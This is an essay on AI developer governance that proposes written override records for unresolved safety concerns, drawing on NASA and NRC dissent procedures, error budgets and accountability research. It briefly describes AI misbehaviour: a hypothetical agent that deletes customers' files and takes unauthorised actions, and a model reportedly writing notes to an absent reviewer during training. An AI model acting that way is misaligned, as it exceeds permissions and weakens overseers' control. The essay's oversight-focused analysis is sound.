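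Google's engineers have a comparable custom for incident reviews, which are written accounts of what went wrong in a system failure and how to prevent another. The reviews are blameless, meaning that reviewers look for causes in the system and don't accuse individuals. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book about how Google runs its services, describes circulating a review of the month and praising good reviews in front of senior managers. In one case, an engineer released a change that took down an important service for four minutes, but he quickly reversed it. He received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff, including the company's founders.

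The applause probably made it easier for others to admit mistakes. But Google was celebrating someone who had fixed an outage quickly, and a colleague whose extra test had stopped a similar change from going out would have had no outage to talk about. The book also gives no comparison showing whether praise led to better reviews or fewer failures. An AI developer that adopts this practice should also write reviews of prevented problems in the same format and praise those too.

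### Thank-you cards and attendance awards

The best experimental evidence concerns ordinary office work. Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2014), in *Employee Recognition and Performance*, hired 363 people, mainly students, for a three-hour data-entry job in Germany at a flat wage of 25 euros. The workers sat in rooms of eight and didn't know they were in an experiment. After two hours, some randomly chosen groups unexpectedly received thank-you cards signed by the head of the research institute. In some of these groups everyone got a card, and in others only the best three workers or the single best worker did. The table compares these groups' later performance with that of groups without cards.

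| Who received a card | Whole group | Recipients | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | +5.2% | +5.2% | None |
| Best three | +7.3% | +3.3% | More than +10% |
| Best one | +5.6% | Close to zero | +6.6% |

Most of the gain came from people who didn't get a card. Bradler and colleagues think these workers learned they were below the group's standard and wanted to catch up, while recipients were returning a favour. If they are right, a whole team can learn from a public thank-you what the company regards as normal. That would be useful where engineers aren't sure whether colleagues log vague worries about a model.

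The experiment covered one hour of typing, and the participants knew how to type more. Someone who wants to find more faults in a model may not know where to look, and can easily raise trivial concerns instead. The cards were also a surprise, so nobody could work towards getting one.

An award that people expect can backfire. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, examined an attendance award that a laundry company introduced at one of its five plants. Workers who had often been late became more punctual, but only temporarily, and some gamed the eligibility rules. Workers who had always been punctual lost motivation, apparently because the company was now rewarding others for something they had done all along. An earlier version, *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs* (2013), estimated that productivity fell by 6% to 8% among workers with perfect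 attendance or high output, and by 1.4% across the whole plant. Only one plant had the award and the company didn't choose it at random, so this is weaker causal evidence than the German experiment.

The two results are compatible, because a company can publish its definition of a prevented issue and still thank people at irregular times instead of awarding a monthly prize with fixed rules. It should also recognise the tester who has run careful checks for two years without finding anything dramatic. A scheme that honours only dramatic catches could discourage that tester, as the laundry's award seems to have discouraged its most reliable workers.

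### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also signal that it doesn't value people who try to prevent safety problems. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all spoken up about safety. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether that had anything to do with the dismissals.

The most detailed account of OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff suspected the three researchers of passing secrets about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety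 researcher who had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said they had broken the rules more than once and in matters beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to The Indian Express, the company's research leaders said they agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and forgave good-faith mistakes.

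The researchers deny sharing any confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that in his exit call the company accused him of "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. Korbak believes he lost his job for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself.

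Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may have good reason to dismiss someone for careless handling of secrets and also be relieved to lose a critic. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and isn't neutral, but the timing was bound to worry staff whose job is to talk to evaluators. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that would confirm it.

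Even a small perceived risk of punishment can outweigh a generous award. Suppose an engineer thinks that logging a concern has a 20% chance of earning recognition worth $2,000, for an expected gain of $400. If the engineer also sees a 1% chance of losing their job over it, which would cost them $500,000 in pay and shares, the expected loss is $5,000. The award would have to be worth $25,000 to offset this. A $2,000 award is enough only if the engineer puts the chance of losing their job below 1 in 1,250. The survey of apprentice carpenters fits this pattern, since reporting was linked much more strongly to discipline than to rewards.

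Employees who don't know which rule their three colleagues broke can't tell how to protect their own jobs, so the cautious response is to avoid outsiders and controversy. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which protects the people involved as well as the company but leaves other employees guessing what the rule was. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps only partly, because a court rules long after someone has lost the job.

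A developer can reduce this fear while keeping the power to dismiss people who leak. It can give anyone it dismisses specific reasons in writing. Before dismissing someone who has recently raised a safety concern, it can ask a board committee or an outside lawyer to check the evidence, and afterwards tell staff that the check took place. It can also set clear rules for talking to evaluators, as Korbak has asked.

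Anthropic has partly done this. When it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An engineer there can check whether a topic is on the list before discussing it. The rule would not have removed all the risk in a case like OpenAI's, though, because the researchers worried mainly that new architectures would make models harder to monitor, and Anthropic's staff must also be careful when discussing architectures.

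## Writing the rule and the record for overriding a safety concern

An engineer who logs a safety concern needs an answer from someone with the authority to act on it, so an override rule requires the decision owner to give one in writing before going ahead. NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both have formal procedures for staff who disagree with a decision, and many software companies halt releases once a service has failed too often. AI developers can borrow from all of these practices, but each has a feature they shouldn't copy.

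### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA built much of its present system after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) reports that the investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA settled on a milder version, in which senior engineering, safety and medical staff, known as technical authorities, have funding and reporting lines separate from those of the project managers and guide dissenters through the process.

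Under the version of NASA's space flight rules that took effect in December 2024, team members can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent (NASA, 2024). When time permits, the dissenter and the manager on the other side write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. Once both approve it, it goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. Management must give the dissenter a written decision and keep it in the project's records. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

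The joint document is worth copying because it prevents a decision owner from summarising an objection unfairly. It also helps whoever decides next. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which explains an earlier version of the process, points out that even when people try and fail to agree, the attempt gives senior managers an efficient presentation of the issue.

A project manager can go ahead "at risk" while the dispute continues, after telling the next level of both chains. An AI developer should allow this only for steps it can reverse, such as a training run, where staff can return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Publishing a model's weights would not qualify, because nobody can recall the copies.

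An override rule should accept a concern without data if the objector describes what they saw and what harm they fear. NASA's standard of evidence is stricter and should not be copied. NASA (2020) replaced the term "dissenting opinion" with "formal dissent" because the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data, and an accompanying briefing ruled out "vague or unyielding opposition". The testers who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off in April 2025 could not have met that standard.

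A formal process can also save time. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" for disagreements that drag on and distract people. It most often arises when a programme has accepted a risk, some staff still strongly disagree, and nobody has filed a dissent that would force a resolution.

Good procedure doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. NASA had had a formal route for dissent for well over a decade when, in February 2026, it published its findings on the failed crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. Scientific American reported that the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not in the hardware.

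### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

The NRC regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States. Its staff can use a "non-concurrence" to object to a position that is still in draft, or a "differing professional opinion" to object to one the agency has already adopted.

NRC (2023) sets out the second procedure. An employee or contractor normally raises the disagreement informally first. If that fails, they submit a form that describes the agency's position, their own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects that view, and possible alternatives. They also rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and can spend another 10 trying to broker an agreement. If there is no agreement, a panel of experts who had no part in the original decision reviews the case, and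 the objector can suggest members. A senior manager then decides, gives reasons and sets dates for any follow-up work. Only employees, not contractors, can appeal.

NRC managers must also ensure that performance appraisals don't reflect negatively on anyone for using the process, and they should consider recognizing people who raise valuable objections. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the form for them. An AI developer could adopt all this with little change.

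The main weakness has been delay. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision and 77 more for an appeal. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which that would have been too slow. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for up to 10 days with one generator, but the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. NRC staff filed differing opinions against the extensions. A review lasting 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, would have taken about three times as long as the 62 days the reactor was allowed to run.

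The NRC has since shortened its target for resolving differing professional opinions to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The target for non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, is now 11 to 15. Staff first rank each case by safety significance and check whether the agency has already answered it. People assigned to a case now work only on that case, whereas they used to fit it around their normal jobs. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also recommended quicker decisions and "off-ramps" that settle disputes before they escalate.

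In two pilots of the new procedure for drafts, the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are too few to show that the reviews are still thorough, and the reform is part of a political drive to license reactors faster, which is the NRC's own form of deployment pressure. But giving reviewers time for the work is a sensible way to speed up reviews. For AI developers, the non-concurrence is the better model because the agency must answer it before committing itself.

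### Error budgets

Companies that run large online services use error budgets to settle similar arguments in advance. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* helped to popularise the method. Suppose the product team and the engineers responsible for reliability agree that a service must work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. The error budget is then about 43 minutes of failure, and a 30-minute outage uses about 70% of it. The product team can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, ordinary releases stop until the service is back within its target, without anyone having to prove that the next release is dangerous. Urgent repairs and security fixes continue.

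Some companies give senior executives a small number of exceptions per period, sometimes called silver bullets. An executive who uses one to push a release through has fewer left and may have to explain the decision in a formal review.

An AI developer could set a similar allowance for common, moderate harms. A product with a million conversations a day might have an allowance of 3,000 seriously bad ones a month. A fault that affects 0.05% of conversations would use that up in six days. But the method counts failures after they reach users, so it can't replace testing before release. It also doesn't suit catastrophic harm, because no monthly allowance is acceptable for helping people make biological weapons.

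The developer can ration overrides in the same way. Each decision owner might get two a year for serious concerns and need a board committee's approval for a third. Someone else must then judge how serious each concern is, because a decision owner with no overrides left has a reason to call the next one minor. Unused overrides should expire, with no reward for saving them.

### The rule, step by step

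The following procedure combines the NRC's early answer, NASA's joint statement of facts and an error budget's consequences for making exceptions. The deadlines are suggestions for a developer that releases several models a year.

1. The decision owner must write an override record before proceeding if a logged concern is unresolved, the model has failed a required test, or staff have skipped one. Proceeding includes continuing a training run and using a model internally.
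2. Anyone who works with the model can file a concern, including contractors and outside evaluators. A manager or safety reviewer can file on behalf of someone who wants confidentiality.
3. Within one working day, a reviewer outside product development classifies the concern as minor, serious or blocking.
4. The decision owner answers within five working days and always before the decision. If the answer is late, the launch or training run waits.
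5. If they still disagree, the objector and the decision owner write down the facts they agree on. Each then adds their own evidence and reasons.
6. The decision owner signs the record personally. For a serious concern, an executive outside product development must also approve the conditions.
7. The objector, the safety team and managers two levels above the decision owner receive the record that day. The board's safety committee receives every record about a serious concern within a week.
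8. The objector has one working day to appeal to the next level. If the company couldn't reverse the step, it waits for the result.
9. The record expires after 30 days at most, or sooner if the model or its safeguards change. The decision owner must then stop, show that staff have resolved the concern, or write a new record with fresh evidence.
10. If any of the conditions for reversing the decision occurs, staff stop the release or training run first and discuss it afterwards. Any employee can report that a condition has occurred.

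The first step needs to be broad. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. A rule with the same scope would miss many decisions about models that staff already use. The ninth step guards against normalization of deviance by requiring fresh evidence for each renewal.

Most urgent safety decisions are decisions to stop, and the rule requires no record for those, so the common objection that paperwork slows urgent decisions mostly doesn't apply. The OpenAI staff who changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night wouldn't have needed a record. Occasionally a company has an urgent reason to proceed, such as releasing a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using. NASA lets the two sides present an urgent dispute orally, with advance notice two levels up, and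 document it afterwards. A developer could do the same and require the written record within 24 hours. A launch date the company chose itself shouldn't count as an emergency.

Two people might spend half a day each on a record. At 20 records a year, that is 20 days of work, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The bigger drawback is that some launches will have to wait for an answer, and some of those delays will turn out to be unnecessary.

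### What nobody can override, and what needs no record

Some promises lose their value if an executive can set them aside during a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. A concern that such a condition applies should be blocking until someone shows that the condition doesn't apply. The same goes for evidence that a release would break the law, that someone has hidden or altered test results, or that staff haven't run a required test for catastrophic harm. In the last case, the decision owner can remove the block by having staff run the test.

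A blocking rule may still prove wrong. At NASA, a project that wants relief from a requirement must submit its reasons and a risk assessment, and the organisation that set the requirement normally decides. An AI developer can likewise send the question to the board or whoever else adopted the rule. If the rule is bad, whoever adopted it should change it for every model and publish the change. The list of blocking concerns should also be short, or staff will learn to describe them as something else.

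A concern needs only a line in the log if the worst plausible outcome is minor and easy to reverse, such as awkward formatting. Repeated complaints can also get a brief reply if they add no new information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects informal discussions to resolve most disagreements and requires no written records of those discussions.

The reviewer should classify a concern by the harm the objector fears, even when the concern is vague, because the evidence for a serious problem may be weak at first. Someone should also read the minor concerns together every week, because twenty testers who each feel slightly uneasy about a model's tone may have noticed the same fault.

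### The fields of the record

The record can fit on two pages, with test results attached.

| Field | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The concern in the objector's own words | A person who wants to launch may soften the objection when summarising it |
| Evidence on both sides, starting with agreed facts | Later readers can tell a factual mistake from a poor judgement |
| Alternatives considered | A partial release or short delay may be better than either launching in full or cancelling |
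| Reasons for proceeding | A specific reason is one that later evidence can contradict |
| Safeguards, with the person responsible for each | Readers can check whether a safeguard already works or is only a plan |
| Conditions that would reverse the decision | It is easier to agree on a limit before the product has customers |
| Signatory, date and expiry | One person is responsible, and readers know what evidence existed at the time |

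### A failed test five days before launch

Suppose a developer has built an agent that manages customers' files, messages and purchases, and plans to release it on Monday 8 March 2027. On Wednesday 3 March, staff give it 500 test tasks in which it should ask permission before doing anything the customer can't undo. The pass mark is 97%, which allows 15 failures. The agent fails 30 tasks and scores 94%. A tester objects to the launch, but Helen Marsh, the head of agent products, wants to go ahead. The table compares a weak override record with a strong one.

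| Field | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | A tester noted a slightly low score on permissions. | "It deleted files when the user had only asked for a summary. We shouldn't give it customers' files until we know why." |
| Evidence | 94% is close to the pass mark, and the test is harsh. | Agreed facts: the agent failed 22 of 200 deletion tasks and 8 of the 300 others. For launch: the test is harder than normal use, where the previous agent took about 10 unauthorised actions in 20,000 tasks. Against: nobody knows why the new agent does worse. |
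| Alternatives | None | Launch in full, delay for two weeks to retrain, or launch without file deletion. |
| Reasons for proceeding | Customers are waiting, and competitors' agents have similar faults. | Removing deletion prevents the most harmful failures. The other failures are near the permitted rate, and customers can recover from most of them. |
| Safeguards | The team will monitor the launch closely. | Engineers have removed the deletion tool, and the tester has confirmed that the agent can't delete or overwrite files in other ways. Only 5% of customers get access. The on-call engineer checks unauthorised actions every day. |
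| Conditions for reversal | Serious problems emerge. | The agent deletes any file, or takes more than 20 unauthorised actions in a day. The on-call engineer then withdraws it within an hour. |
| Signature | Launch team, March 2027 | Helen Marsh, 5 March 2027. Expires 22 March. |

The first sentence of evidence in the weak record is misleading because 94% sounds close to 97%, even though the agent failed twice as many tasks as the test allows. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, since an agent with a true success rate of 97% would fail 30 or more of 500 tasks less than once in a thousand tests. The rest of the weak record could be written about almost any model launch, and no later event could clearly prove it wrong.

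The strong record doesn't settle the matter either. The agent scores 97.3% without the deletion tasks, just above the pass mark. But the team chose the remaining 300 tasks after seeing the results, and with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to 99%. The concern is therefore unresolved, and the limited launch is still an override. A more cautious executive might reasonably wait two weeks.

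The strong record adds a way to discover a mistake quickly. Suppose the customers in the limited launch give the agent about 20,000 tasks a day. If the agent is no worse than its predecessor, it would exceed 20 unauthorised actions by chance on only about one day in 600. Marsh would therefore find it hard to dismiss a higher count as bad luck, and the on-call engineer wouldn't need her permission to withdraw the agent.

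A lawyer whose client had lost money because of the agent would also want the strong record. In American lawsuits, each side can usually obtain relevant internal documents from the other. Marsh's record would show that a tester had warned her and that she had launched without knowing the cause of the fault. People who expect lawyers to read their records may write less, or make the decision by phone.

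Avoiding the record doesn't remove the danger, because the test results, chat messages and witnesses would still exist. California's complaint against OpenAI already alleges missed warnings, and a developer that had weighed such warnings carefully would want to be able to prove it. A good record can help show reasonable care, but a weak one may be worse than none because it documents the warning without an adequate response.

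The NRC's experience is useful here because anyone can request its records under American freedom of information law. Even so, the NRC requires written objections, and its form lets the objector ask managers to consider publishing the file. The NRC advises staff to avoid naming people in the discussion and to leave out derogatory remarks. Nuclear News reports that staff use the formal process about ten times a year or fewer. That may be because informal discussion works well or because people don't want to put their objections on file.

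An AI developer can give similar advice about wording. Its lawyers can comment in a separate confidential memo, but the decision owner should write the reasons. Trying to make the whole record confidential legal advice would probably fail because the record's main purpose is to explain a business decision. The attempt would also keep the record from many people who need to read it.

### Override records and safety cases

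An override record addresses a single concern, while a safety case is an argument that the whole system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

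A safety case divides the overall claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. For Marsh's agent, one claim might be that it won't destroy customers' files without permission. The evidence would be a test score of at least 97%, and the argument would be that the test tasks are at least as hard as real ones. The agent scored 94%, so that part of the case fails. The override record replaces it with the argument that the agent can't delete files because engineers have removed its means of doing so. Someone then has to update the safety case so that it describes the product customers have.

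Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout its development, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Kroll and colleagues similarly count documentation among the rituals that AI developers can perform without considering how doing so improves safety.

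Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is plausible, since someone assigned to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Override records partly counter this because they preserve the objector's words and the evidence against proceeding. Attaching them to the safety case would give its readers a list of known weak points to examine first.

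If developers have to justify safety during training, as OpenAI proposed in September 2026, they will need override records for training decisions too. These decisions come more often than launches, so the records should expire within days. Suppose Anthropic's staff had noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an absent reviewer and decided to continue training. They would record the last checkpoint without the behaviour and the frequency of notes at which they would stop the run, and the record would expire at the next checkpoint.

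If training and launch have separate documents, a concern could also get lost between them. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by stage, such as a separate one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the next. If the training team closed its override records when the run ended, the person deciding on the launch might never learn that staff had doubted the model from the start. Any concern still unresolved at the end of training should therefore stay open, and the launch's decision owner should have to answer it and sign a new record.

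## Whether having to justify an override changes decisions

A decision owner who wants to launch may write the override record and launch anyway. The best evidence that requiring a written reason can change the decision comes from American primary care, where clinicians often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis although the drugs rarely help. Elsewhere in medicine, people have responded to a similar requirement by leaving fields blank or typing random letters.

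### The antibiotic trial

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month cluster-randomised trial of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers assigned whole practices, not individual clinicians, to each intervention, which stopped colleagues who shared an office from influencing each other across groups. Every clinician first received some education on the prescribing guidelines.

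The researchers then tested three interventions. One, suggested alternatives, showed a list of other treatments to clinicians who entered a diagnosis such as bronchitis. Another, peer comparison, regularly emailed clinicians to tell them whether they were among the "top performers", the colleagues with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing.

With accountable justification, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic was asked to type a reason, which went into the patient's record as a justification note. If the clinician left the box empty, the words "no justification given" appeared in the record. Cancelling the order avoided the note.

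Each practice had none, one, two or all three interventions, which made eight groups. The main outcome was the share of visits for flu, acute bronchitis and nonspecific upper respiratory infections that ended with an antibiotic prescription. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more prescribing fell than it did in control practices.

| Intervention | Start | Month 18 | Extra fall (95% confidence interval) |
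|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

Prescribing also fell a lot in the control practices, perhaps because the clinicians had just studied the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. Prescribing fell 18 points with accountable justification, so only about 7 of those points are due to the requirement. That is still a large effect for having to type one sentence, equal to about 70 fewer unnecessary prescriptions per 1,000 visits.

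Meeker and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the interventions strengthened or weakened each other, but with only about six practices in each of the eight groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate interaction. The interventions may also have harmed some patients. In practices that had both accountable justification and peer comparison, about 1.4% of patients who didn't get an antibiotic came back with a possible bacterial infection, compared with about 0.4% in control practices. People who have to justify only one of two choices may sometimes avoid that choice even when it is right.

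A clinician could also avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, which would make the prompt's effect look larger than it was. Similarly, a decision owner could avoid having to justify an override by persuading a reviewer to call a serious concern minor.

Other trials give weaker support. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a randomised pilot of the same three interventions, none of which significantly affected prescribing for diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics. An effect would have been hard to detect, because prescribing for those diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the pilot's clinicians. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children's care, found that programmes with accountability and feedback worked more consistently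 than stand-alone digital tools. Because the review groups accountability with feedback, it can't separate the effect of giving a written reason from the effect of seeing one's own results.

### After the prompts stopped

The researchers then ended the interventions and measured prescribing again a year later. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) reports the results, and Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) summarises them. The table's last column shows how much prescribing rose relative to the control practices, where it was still falling.

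| Intervention | When it ended | 12 months later | Relative rise in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education only (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 3.8 (−10.3 to 17.9) |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 6.5 (4.2 to 8.8) |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |

The gap between accountable justification and control shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 within a year, a loss of about four-fifths of the benefit. Peer comparison kept more than half of its advantage. One plausible explanation is that clinicians who had been told they were "top performers" came to see restraint as part of being good at their job, while the request for a reason influenced decisions only as long as it kept appearing on the screen.

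The effect of peer comparison doesn't last indefinitely either. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* follows 29 practices through a programme of education and peer feedback. Antibiotic prescribing for respiratory illnesses fell from 35.2% of visits to 23.0% during the programme, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the drop.

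A developer therefore shouldn't expect staff to keep justifying overrides out of habit once the rule is lifted. If it suspends the requirement during a busy quarter, when deployment pressure is likely to be strongest, the old behaviour will probably return.

### Blank fields and random letters

Hospital prescribing software alerts the clinician when a drug may interact with another or the dose looks unsafe. The clinician can override the alert, often after picking a reason from a menu. Clinicians in many hospitals override most alerts, even though this process closely resembles accountable justification. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, so some systems mostly raise false alarms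 and others are mostly right.

The reasons recorded for overrides are often worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians chose no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. They typed their own reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

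Even a sensible-looking reason is weak evidence that someone thought carefully about an override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in American primary care. The most common reason, given in 44% of cases, was that the clinician would monitor the patient as recommended. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides, or 32%, to be inappropriate because they put patients at risk of seizures, dangerously low blood pressure and other harm, or made the treatment less effective. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases, and in several of those, the explanation was that another provider had recommended the drug. The equivalent reasons at an AI developer would be "we will monitor closely" and "leadership has approved this".

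### Why the same requirement works in one place and fails in another

The alerts in the antibiotic trial differed from ordinary ones in who would read the reason, how often clinicians had to give one, and how often the warning was right.

In the trial, the doctor's note went into the patient's record, where a colleague might read it at the next visit. If the doctor left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given", which looks bad next to a doctor's name. A menu choice in an alert system usually ends up in a database that nobody opens in the normal course of work.

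Clinicians also rarely had to give a justification. The trial recorded 16,959 of the relevant visits over 18 months, or fewer than four per clinician per month. At the original prescribing rate, a clinician would have had to justify an antibiotic for one of these illnesses about once a month. The request for a justification was usually warranted, because guidelines advise against antibiotics for nearly all patients with these diagnoses.

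Evidence from kidney alerts suggests that frequency and accuracy don't fully explain why prescribers override alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these warnings, and only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate, so the warnings were usually right. Alerts weren't especially common either, since the system's 1,718 prescribers each saw an average of about 115 alerts of all kinds over three years, or roughly three a month.

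Repetition probably still matters. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% among those who received fewer, though they may also have had different patients. But if clinicians override correct, infrequent warnings this often, the prompts may well fail because nobody reads the reasons clinicians give. This is the most plausible interpretation of studies that differ in many other ways, but no trial has compared the same prompt with and without someone reading the responses.

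For an AI developer, the easiest precaution is to give every override record a named reader who has to respond to it. If the reader can't say after five minutes which risk the decision owner accepted and why, the reader should send it back.

### When accountability improves thinking

For decades, psychologists have studied how having to justify a decision affects people's judgement, both in laboratories and in workplaces. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) list 211 studies with 266 experiments on accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the earlier research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can improve judgement, have no effect on it or make it worse.

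People are most likely to think hard and question themselves if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their decision. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if they believe it is well informed, entitled to ask, and more interested in accuracy and in how they decided than in a particular result. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock says that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

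People who have to justify a decision tend to move towards what their audience wants if they already know it, which takes less effort than weighing the evidence. If they don't know, they try to anticipate objections from several directions. If they have already committed themselves, they spend most of their effort on reasons why they were right, and their views can become more extreme. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that tested these three predictions, and the results broadly fitted them.

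In an earlier experiment of Tetlock's, people read the evidence from a murder trial. Readers normally give too much weight to whatever they see first. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, people processed the evidence more carefully if they knew before reading it that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards didn't help, presumably because they had already absorbed the evidence with that bias.

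Accountability can also make people worse at ignoring irrelevant information. Someone who expects to be questioned may try to use every detail in the file, whether or not it bears on the answer, so a long override record does not necessarily mean the decision was made carefully.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know what those they answer to want to hear. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with real advertising agency staff, in which accountability didn't always lead them to stress the most accurate information and could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A National Academies volume makes a related point about intelligence analysts, whose private thinking may shift towards self-criticism or self-justification depending on who reviews them, and whose public statements may shift too.

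These findings support requiring the override record before the decision, but even that may be too late. A head of product who has promised customers a March release is committed well before a test fails on 3 March. Her record will probably contain some self-justification, even if she is honest. The company could reduce this by having her write down, before the tests begin, which results would make her delay. She would then be held to a standard she set before she knew whether the model would meet it.

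The choice of reader matters for the same reason. If the chief executive has told everyone the launch must happen this quarter, a decision owner writing for them knows what to say. A safety lead who always wants a delay is just as predictable, and may provoke a defensive reply. A director or senior engineer who has taken no position on the launch would be better, provided they know enough to spot a bad argument. They should not share an opinion until they have read the record.

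### British ministers and written directions

Senior officials in the British government have long been able to make ministers take responsibility for disputed spending decisions. The top civil servant in each department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the official thinks is irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written direction, and must comply if the minister issues one. The correspondence goes to the government's independent auditor and to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and departments now normally publish it.

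Ministers issued hardly any directions in the first half of the 2010s. They issued several a year in 2018 and 2019, partly because departments had to prepare for Brexit before Parliament had passed the relevant laws, and close to 20 in 2020, when the government was spending heavily on its pandemic response.

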